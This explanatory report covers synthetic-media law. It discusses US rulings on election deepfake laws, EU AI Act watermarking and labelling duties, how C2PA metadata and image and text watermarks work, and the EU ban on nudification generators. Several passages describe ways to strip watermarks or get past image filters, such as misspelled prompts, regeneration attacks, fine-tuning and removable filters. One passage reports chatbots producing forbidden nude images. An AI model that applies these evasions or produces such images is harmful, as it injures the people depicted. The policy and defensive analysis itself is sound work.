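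Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody could reliably say whether it harmed her prospects. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position.

In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar result in another case brought by The Babylon Bee. The state's Act 191 applied to people who distributed deceptive election ads in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing people's votes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed her decision as a victory for satirical commentary.

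The Montana case began with campaign mailers in which a political committee had altered photographs of three candidates to show them with pride flags and buttons stating their preferred pronouns, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The day before the court hearing, he concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

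Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, treating the law as a restriction on both content and viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Like Mendez, she found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but that the law was too broad. She blocked enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges should generally not extend an injunction's protection to people who have not sued. Montana can still enforce its law against everyone else, although another defendant could raise the same arguments.

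All three of these laws let at least some people publish a deepfake if they labelled it. Minnesota's law is stricter, yet it has lasted longer, mainly because its opponents ran into procedural problems. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law in February 2026 because state representative Mary Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask. That delay has no bearing on whether the law is constitutional. If a court reaches that question and follows Mendez's reasoning, the law will be difficult to uphold, because it depends on an intent to influence an election and does not exempt labelled deepfakes.

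Maryland's law is closer to what Mendez suggested, since it requires some harm to voters. It would probably still face strict scrutiny, because whether a video is illegal depends on what it shows.

### Section 230 is a separate obstacle

California's other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. In the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. He did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. California agreed not to enforce the law against the services that Section 230 protects.

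Section 230 would not help the group that made the fake confession, because it protects a company only from liability for content that someone else provided. It is less clear whether it protects a company whose own model generated a fake, because a court might decide that the company helped to create the content. Congress could amend Section 230 or require platforms to remove election deepfakes, as it did for intimate images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but any such law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which Congress can't change by statute.

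In December 2025 a judge threw out the social network X's Section 230 claim against Minnesota's deepfake law because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. The law can apply to people who agree with others to spread a deepfake, but the judge found no sign that X makes its terms of service with users for that purpose (quoted in Goldman (2025), *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*). The judge left X's free-speech claim for later.

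Maryland seems to have tried to avoid the problem. Its election administrator can ask a court to order the removal of misinformation about voting, but not from online services that host other people's posts.

### Rules for generators and their developers

The First Amendment still applies to a law that regulates a company instead of a speaker. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools depends on what a picture shows, and xAI argues that the ban violates free speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that a judge refused in September 2026 to suspend the ban. xAI had sued five days before the law was due to take effect, and the judge thought the company would have acted sooner if it had feared irreparable harm.

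That decision was based on timing, but Minnesota may also have a better free speech argument than California had. MPR News (2026) suggested that a law on AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than one on election material. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. The newer ban's breadth, which Masnick criticised, will be harder to defend.

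Some laws instead regulate how developers build models, and the most common kind requires them to publish information. This counts as compelled speech, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts can review it at three levels:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law tells someone what to say.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
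- **The most lenient review** covers factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative model. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He applied intermediate scrutiny, treating the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He said xAI might still win as the case develops.

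xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed and wants strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which include transparency duties for AI developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, has sided against the company and argues for a relaxed standard.

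SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments. A company's judgement about how dangerous its model might be is more open to dispute than a list of its data sources. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. It has also let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treat AI in the same way, a requirement to publish test results would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk.

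A law that requires a developer to test a model or protect its weights from theft should be even safer from a free speech challenge. It regulates what the company does, and a company can comply without publishing anything or changing what its model tells users. Courts generally allow rules on conduct that affect speech only incidentally. In August 2026 a judge rejected technology companies' claim that the addictive features of their social media feeds were protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California in the case. That order concerned feeds for children, so it supports safety rules on AI models only indirectly.

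The purpose of a test would also matter. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon concerns a dangerous capability. But if a state made developers test for "misinformation" and retrain their models until the answers changed, a court could reasonably see that as control of speech.

### Whether code and model outputs are speech

Developers can argue that even safety rules regulate speech, because building a model involves writing code and choosing how the model will answer. xAI made a version of this argument in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The company says the law would make Grok promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* describes the case as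 a potential test of whether a developer's design and tuning choices are protected expression.

Courts have only partly settled whether the First Amendment protects software and what it produces. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban was aimed at what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether AI outputs or model weights are protected.

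Free-speech protection is harder to claim for a model's weights than for source code, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything. A developer who wants to publish them could still argue that a ban restricts the exchange of scientific information. A company that keeps its weights secret could hardly use that argument against a duty to guard them.

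## Duties to mark and label generated content

The American election laws rely on campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The EU's AI Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, but it also requires the company behind the generator to embed a hidden mark in the generator's output. Both duties are in Article 50 and began to apply on 2 August 2026.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers can take costs into account.

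Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, to disclose that a deepfake they make with it is artificial. They must do so no later than when a person first sees or hears it. A similar rule covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Both rules have exemptions.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
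| Hidden mark | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Help with standard editing; source code; very short strings; some business-to-business and industrial uses |
| Visible label on deepfakes | Deployers | Personal, non-professional use; uses authorised by law to fight crime. Art, satire and fiction need only a discreet disclosure |
| Visible label on public-interest text | Deployers | Personal and crime-fighting uses, as above; text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

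The exemption for personal use could cover a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). If the man who faked a nude picture of his coworker lived in France, Article 50 would probably not require him to label it, although other laws might punish him for making or sharing it. The provider of the app he used would still have to mark the file. The political group behind the fabricated confession would have to label its ad, because running a campaign is not a personal activity.

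The exemption for reviewed text is also wide. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person signs off on it. The rationale is that readers can hold that person responsible for mistakes. But a regulator would find it hard to tell a careful edit from a quick glance.

Both duties also depend on how much AI involvement is enough to trigger them. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat cropping, colour correction and compression as minor changes, whereas altering a face or inserting an object changes the substance of a picture. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) lists harder cases, such as beauty filters and extended backgrounds. The Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the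 transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before companies had to comply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, postponed several of the Act's deadlines. Companies whose generators were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks required by Article 50(2), but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that deployers got no extension for visible labels. Nobody has to mark content already in circulation before August, according to COBALT, another law firm. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Faegre Drinker notes.

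Article 50 applies to AI systems but doesn't explicitly apply to the general-purpose models inside them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model, the start-up is responsible for marking the chatbot's output. It will often want the model's developer to add the marks, because the developer can do so once for all products built on the model.

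### The code of practice

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, fills in the details. The code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't prove that a company complies with Article 50. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI, which must still comply with Article 50 where it applies to them and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

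Providers that sign the code agree to:

1. attach digitally signed metadata to any file format that can carry it;
2. put an imperceptible watermark in the content itself;
3. offer a detector, free of charge for most users;
4. test the marks against ordinary processing and deliberate attacks; and
5. make their detectors work with those of other companies by 2 February 2027.

The code calls for two layers of marking, metadata and a watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Ordinary text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark.

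A provider has to check whether its marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, but the code sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each provider tests its marks against internal benchmarks and reports the results, which regulators can review. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes that, after six standard transformations, a detector should still recognise at least 70% of marked items while wrongly flagging no more than one unmarked item in 10,000.

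Under the code, a deployer's visible label has to contain the letters "AI", and the Commission offers free icons. User tests in several EU countries found that people understood an icon better when it also included a word such as "modified". An audio-only deepfake should open with a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound. A film can disclose its deepfakes in the credits, and an art gallery can do so on the entrance ticket.

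### How signed metadata works

The press-standards body IPTC says that only one existing technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. This is C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a generator that supports C2PA makes a picture, it goes through the following steps:

1. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone alters the picture.
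2. It writes a manifest that contains the hash and states which tool made the picture.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that belongs to the provider.
4. It attaches the signed manifest to the file.

Anyone can then check the picture with free software, which recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the provider's public certificate to confirm the signature. The hashes won't match if somebody has repainted part of the picture, and the signature check will fail if the manifest has been rewritten.

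No available computer can break the signature, so a forger would need to steal a signing key or trick its owner. But anyone can remove the manifest by taking a screenshot, and many social networks discard it when they compress an upload. A missing manifest is therefore very weak evidence about whether a picture is real.

### How an image watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva describe three leading methods for diffusion models, two of which alter the random noise from which generation starts. Tree-Ring arranges some of this noise in concentric rings, visible only after a mathematical transformation, and then generates the picture as usual. To detect the mark, software runs the diffusion process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.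 Gaussian Shading draws the starting noise from a restricted region that the detector can recognise.

The third method, Stable Signature, fine-tunes the last part of the generator, which converts the compressed picture into pixels, so that every image the generator produces contains the same string of binary digits. If the string has 48 digits, an unmarked photograph would match about 24 of them by chance, and 41 or more only about once in three million times. A detector that requires 41 matches can therefore tolerate up to seven errors from compression or cropping and still rarely flag an unmarked photograph.

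These methods withstand accidental damage much better than deliberate attacks. For example, an attacker can add noise to a marked picture and have a different diffusion model remove it. The new picture looks almost the same, but the second model has redrawn the fine detail that contained the mark. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that, in combination, pushed detection rates below 50% for all three methods with only moderate resources.

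### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels in which to hide a signal, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token $k$ a score $l_k$, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list $G$ and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the score of every green token:

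$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,l_k+\delta\,g_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,l_j+\delta\,g_j}}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The division depends on the preceding token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", and the next word is equally likely to be "grey" or "overcast". If only "grey" is green and the bonus is 2, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus makes little difference when one word is already almost certain to come next. If "Mathematica" has a 99.9% probability of following "Principia" but is red, its probability falls only to about 99.3%.

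The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens by someone who doesn't know the key should contain about $\gamma T$ green tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual count $n$ is above that number, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{n-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

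If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 140, the z-score is 40 divided by 7.1, or about 5.7. The table compares this text with three others, assuming that 70% of the tokens in marked text are green and that rewriting destroys the pattern in half the tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z-score | Chance of a score this high without a watermark |
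|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 100 million |
| Marked text, half rewritten | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 400 |
| Marked text, half rewritten | 2,000 | 1,200 | 8.9 | Practically zero |
| Marked text, very short | 50 | 35 | 2.8 | About 1 in 400 |

With a threshold of 2.8, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 25 of them, or 1 in 400. With a higher threshold, the detector would miss the short text and the rewritten one. This is why the code exempts very short passages and lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, police and researchers.

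Each green list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one word can also disrupt the pattern in the next. A thorough paraphrase removes most of the signal, but some often survives because people tend to keep phrases from the original. In tests that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published later in 2023, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise marked text that people had heavily paraphrased, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Translating the text into another language replaces nearly every token and is likely to remove this kind of watermark entirely.

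### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and then changed how its Claude models choose words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "grey" and "overcast", and Anthropic replaces this number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Both words should come up about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices follow the expected sequence. The watermark doesn't favour one group of words overall, so Stan's description of it as a nudge towards one of two groups is closer to the green-list method.

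Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly played with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but anyone who knows the digits and sees a record of the moves could work out where the moves came from.

The EU's rules have affected Claude users everywhere, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit its text watermark to one region and so applies it worldwide. By December 2026 it had also added the watermark to older models, according to its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of those models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Files such as pictures get C2PA metadata.

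This is probably the clearest case so far of a synthetic-media law changing how a leading language model generates text. But the change affects only the final choice among words the model had already scored as suitable. Anthropic didn't have to make the model less capable or alter what it had learned.

The announcement drew plenty of criticism. A TechRadar headline quoted a prediction that Claude was about to start "hemorrhaging customers". Some critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, a professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts.

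Bontcheva was defending her own code, but experiments also support her view. Google DeepMind used the watermark on some of its Gemini chatbot's answers to real users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Such ratings could miss a subtle loss of style, but they would probably have revealed a serious decline.

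Stan mainly objects that the watermark covers too much. The AI Act exempts standard editing, and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example, yet Claude's output carries the mark even when someone asks only for proofreading. Anthropic replies that a watermark can affect only the words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects four commas in an email, it copies everything else, so a detector has almost nothing to find. That answer is convincing for light proofreading but not for heavier help. If a Polish researcher has Claude translate her own article into English, Claude chooses every word, and the whole translation carries the watermark.

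A detector can't distinguish that researcher from someone who had Claude write the article from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges this and says a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It also acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark. An employer or university that treated a positive result as proof of cheating would therefore punish some honest people and miss cheats who had completely rewritten the text.

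Most people can't yet check for themselves whether a text is AI-generated. In early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector was still in a private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, although anyone could use Anthropic's free tool for checking files. The code permits this restriction while text detectors remain unreliable. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a post about a local election would have to ask someone with access to check it.

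### China, California and India

Other governments have written marking rules of their own, and they differ most in what they require of platforms.

| | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Content covered | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video, text, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video | Realistic images, audio, video |
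| Hidden mark | Required | Required in file metadata; watermark encouraged | Required | Required where technically feasible |
| Visible label | From deployers, on deepfakes and some text | From services, where content could mislead | Generator must offer one as an option | From generators and large platforms |
| Duty on platforms | Labelling suggested as one way to reduce risks | Check for marks and add labels | Show origin data from January 2027 | Ask uploaders, verify the answers and label |

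China already had rules on deepfakes when it introduced its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The measures require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform should label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only technical traces of AI, it should label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. A company that provides an AI generator can give a user a copy without a visible label, but the user must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

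California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector and put hidden information in each generated file, including the provider's name and the system's version. The Act leaves out text, so it does not require Anthropic to watermark Claude's prose. The legislature postponed the Act's start from January 2026 to August, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that it came into force in the same week as the EU's rules. From January 2027, websites that host generators for others to download must not knowingly offer any that don't add the required marks.

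India amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026. The amendment requires services that let people create realistic synthetic media to label it and, where feasible, embed a permanent identifier. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The amendment exempts routine editing.

The Chinese and Indian rules apply again when someone uploads a fake, which makes it harder for the fake to reach viewers without a label. They also give platforms a reason to wrongly label genuine videos, since a platform is more likely to get into trouble for missing a fake than for labeling a real video. In the EU, a generator could mark a deepfake correctly and viewers might still never find out, because Article 50 doesn't require social networks to look for the mark. The Digital Services Act separately requires platforms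 with more than 45 million monthly EU users to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and basic rights. It lists labeling deepfakes as one way to do this, but lets platforms choose their own measures.

### Whether platforms show the marks

The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is the most detailed recent test of what platforms do. They collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for keywords related to AI and to the risks named in the Digital Services Act, and had experts examine 500 of them. They also uploaded content from ten popular AI generators to the four platforms.

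All four platforms now add some labels automatically. But they had labeled only 33% of the posts on risky subjects that the experts identified as deepfakes. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The keyword search was designed to find risky material, so the figure doesn't apply to social media as a whole.

The uploads were an easier test because the files carried standard signals of their AI origin that the platforms could have read. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. They also commonly removed the signals after upload, so anyone who downloaded a file and reposted it elsewhere would pass on a copy with less evidence of its origin.

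Rijsbosch and colleagues also review earlier audits. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI-generated posts it identified on TikTok and fewer than a quarter of those on Instagram, and creators had added most of those labels themselves. In 2026 the publication Indicator tested platforms by uploading content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models. YouTube labelled roughly half of it, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. The audits used different samples and methods, so their results are hard to compare, but they suggest that platforms have been missing many marks they could read.

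The latest audit was also too early to show how well Article 50 works. Its screenshots date from August 2026, when providers of older generators still had more than three months to add marks. Better marking should make labeling easier for platforms, but they also failed to label files that already carried the signals.

Platforms seem to remove synthetic media more often than they label it. Sekwenz examined a public EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. Of about 153 million reports in the "synthetic media" category up to April 2026, roughly 130 million involved removing content and 1.4 million involved labelling it. Facebook submitted more than three-quarters of the total. The database may miss many routine labels, and it doesn't show that platforms removed the content because it was synthetic.

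More labels would not necessarily make people better informed. Rijsbosch and colleagues review some studies which found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content, and others which found that labels reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in unlabelled misleading posts. If a network labels two-thirds of its deepfakes, viewers may reasonably but wrongly assume that the remaining third are real.

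### What a mark reveals about a model

Marks can help an investigator trace a fake to the software that made it. Under the EU code, metadata only has to record that AI generated or altered the content, but the code encourages companies to add the system's name, its provider and the time of creation, and allows them to include the model's version number. A watermark identifies whoever holds its key. If the same company's watermark turned up in hundreds of fake nudes, a regulator would know whose safeguards to inspect. The regulator might still not know who typed the prompts, since some watermarks, such as Anthropic's, contain nothing that identifies a user.

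A mark also doesn't show what else the model can do. Anthropic watermarks the text of both Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and Claude Fable 5.2, a much more capable one. Suppose someone asked both for help with a biological weapon, and each wrote 500 words, but Haiku's answer was useless and Fable's was dangerous. The detector could find that Claude had probably written both answers, but not that Fable's was dangerous. Someone would have to test the models to find out which one was dangerous, and Article 50 doesn't require that.

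## Duties on companies that release image and video generators

Article 50 of the AI Act does not stop a company from offering a generator that makes fake nudes of real people, as long as the generator marks them. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned companies from releasing such a generator in the EU without adequate safeguards. The ban also covers generators of child sexual abuse material. Article 5 already prohibited a short list of AI practices, including social scoring. According to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, the Commission found that the list did not cover these generators.

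The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus regulation that also postponed the deadline for hidden marks. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as part of a package that delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release about the vote, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". The law can also apply to general-purpose generators that nobody designed to make nudes, but it allows even undressing software to stay on sale if it reliably obtains the consent of the people in the pictures.

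### The material the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexual activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the generation itself, so a woman who posed for a nude photograph has not agreed to let software make another.

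Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, which the EU defined in a 2011 directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the material can be wholly synthetic.

Most of the detail is in recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the regulation. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override an article. Under recital 12, the person must look realistic, but the scene need not. If the man in the earlier example used software to show his coworker naked on the moon, the ban would still cover the picture as long as her face or body looked credible. It wouldn't cover a cartoon or a physically impossible body. The ban has no exception for satire, so it covers a lifelike nude of a prime minister even if every viewer understands that it's satire. Even if the coworker objects to a picture of her in a bikini, the ban doesn't cover it unless it exposes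 her intimate parts.

The ban also does not cover edits that neither expose more of a person's body nor change the sexual activity shown. The recital's examples are mild, such as changing the background or the brightness. A court would probably not apply this exception to a face swap that puts a woman's face on a pornographic actor's body, since the software has generated new material that depicts her. Read literally, though, the exception might seem to cover the swap, because the new video exposes no more than the original did.

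### The test for providers

Article 5(1a) limits the ban to certain systems. To decide whether a provider has broken it, a regulator would work through these questions:

1. Can the system generate the forbidden material?
2. Is that its intended purpose? If so, the ban applies.
3. If not, do its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification?
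4. If so, does it lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct any misuse that comes to light? If it does, the ban applies.

The word "reproducible" protects a provider whose system produces one image that nobody can generate again. The fourth question has two parts, so a company with good filters could still break the law if it ignored reports that users had bypassed the filters.

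The regulation also forbids using a system to make this material, even if the provider has met its own obligations. This prohibition applies only to deployers, so, like the labelling duty, it leaves out personal uses such as the man's fake of his coworker. A blackmail gang or a pornographic website would have a much weaker claim to be acting personally. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the prohibition covers anyone who uses an app in this way, which is probably too broad.

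The second sentence of recital 12 may be the most important one for developers of powerful models. It states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video and audio. A company can train a model, discover that it can generate convincing nudes of celebrities, and keep improving it. The company's duty begins when it places a system on the market or puts one into service. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, so an advertising agency that built an image tool for its staff might need safeguards too.

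### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards but does not require any particular one. The table sorts them by whether they would still work after a user downloaded the model.

| Safeguard in recital 12 | What it involves | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing sexual or illegal images before training | Works until someone retrains the model |
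| Refusal training | Teaching the model to decline requests | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Hidden instructions, limits on what the tool returns | A user can remove them |
| Prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering | Separate software that checks requests and pictures | A user can remove them |
| Usage restrictions | Terms of service, age limits, blocked features | Only the licence terms remain |
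| Abuse detection | Looking for patterns of misuse across accounts | Doesn't work, because the developer sees nothing |
| Notice and action | Responding to reports from victims and users | The developer can fix or withdraw its own copy only |

Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art. They must also demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or make it sufficiently unlikely, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The state-of-the-art requirement will become stricter as filters improve, so a safeguard that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. A small company can't excuse weak safeguards just by saying that better filters were too expensive, but it can still argue about cost because the measures must also be "reasonable" for the specific system.

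The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, 0.52% of adversarial prompts in the sexual category got a forbidden picture past the safeguards. At that rate, a million such attempts would produce 5,200 forbidden pictures. A regulator could call this a sufficient reduction because the filters stopped nearly all the attempts, or decide that 5,200 pictures is too many. "Sufficiently reduce" suggests that the law does not require perfection, but the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and a court will have to reconcile the two.

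Some companies sell generators for legal pornography. Under recital 12, providers of systems meant to make intimate pictures of real people should be able to collect the depicted person's consent and prove it later. Medical software and virtual fitting rooms can continue on similar terms. The ban does not require consent for a fitting room that never exposes intimate parts.

### Four products under the test

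| Product | Does the ban apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | Yes, unless it reliably obtains consent | Its purpose |
| Hosted chatbot with weak image filters | Probably | How easily users get forbidden pictures, and how its filters compare with the best |
| Open-weight image model trained on cleaned data | Probably not | Whether the weights are a "system", and how much a user has to modify them |
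| Text-only model | No | It makes no images, video or audio |

Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that customers of undressing apps can register with just an email address, get the first few pictures free, and use an ordinary portrait as the source. Because such an app's purpose is to undress people, a regulator would not need to examine its filters. The owner might add a box for customers to tick if they have permission, but the law requires consent from the person in the picture, which a customer's tick does not prove. Renaming the app a "photo editor" would not help much either, because it would still produce nudes foreseeably and without safeguards.

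NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, in the ban's first days, that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU.

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot that refuses to undress the woman in a photograph but complies if the user misspells a word. The company did not design the chatbot to do this, so its purpose is lawful. The outcome is foreseeable, because users have been getting past filters with misspellings for years. Investigators could show that the outcome is reproducible by typing the same request 20 times. Because they would not have modified the chatbot, the company's only defense would be its safeguards.

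A filter that only checks the request for forbidden words is well behind the state of the art. OpenAI also checks the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, and a company that did neither would struggle to justify that. Grok, as it worked in December 2025, would probably have failed the test easily, at least for pictures that exposed intimate parts. A company with filters as good as OpenAI's would have a strong defence, but it could lose that defence if users posted a working way around the filters on a public forum and the company did nothing about it for months.

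A developer might remove sexual images from an image model's training data and then publish the weights. It is uncertain whether the weights count as a system. If they do, the next question is whether a user can get forbidden pictures without "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. Deleting the line of code that switches on a filter is surely not significant, so a developer who relied only on a removable filter would be in a weak position.

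Fine-tuning is harder to classify. It seems like a significant modification because it changes the model's behaviour by training it on new pictures. But Hawkins and colleagues found that it takes little time or equipment, and many users can download an adapter that someone else has made. The developer is probably safe if courts focus on the nature of the change, but if they focus on how easy it is to make, cleaning the training data may not be enough to protect the developer.

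Kamachee and colleagues found far fewer sexual variants for the filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which the developer could cite as evidence that cleaning "demonstrably" reduces the risk.

Recital 12 makes some allowance for open releases. When users get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures only if these are reasonable given how it released the system. A developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded, but it can publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one from its own page and ask hosting sites to remove abusive variants. A regulator might reasonably expect it to do all three.

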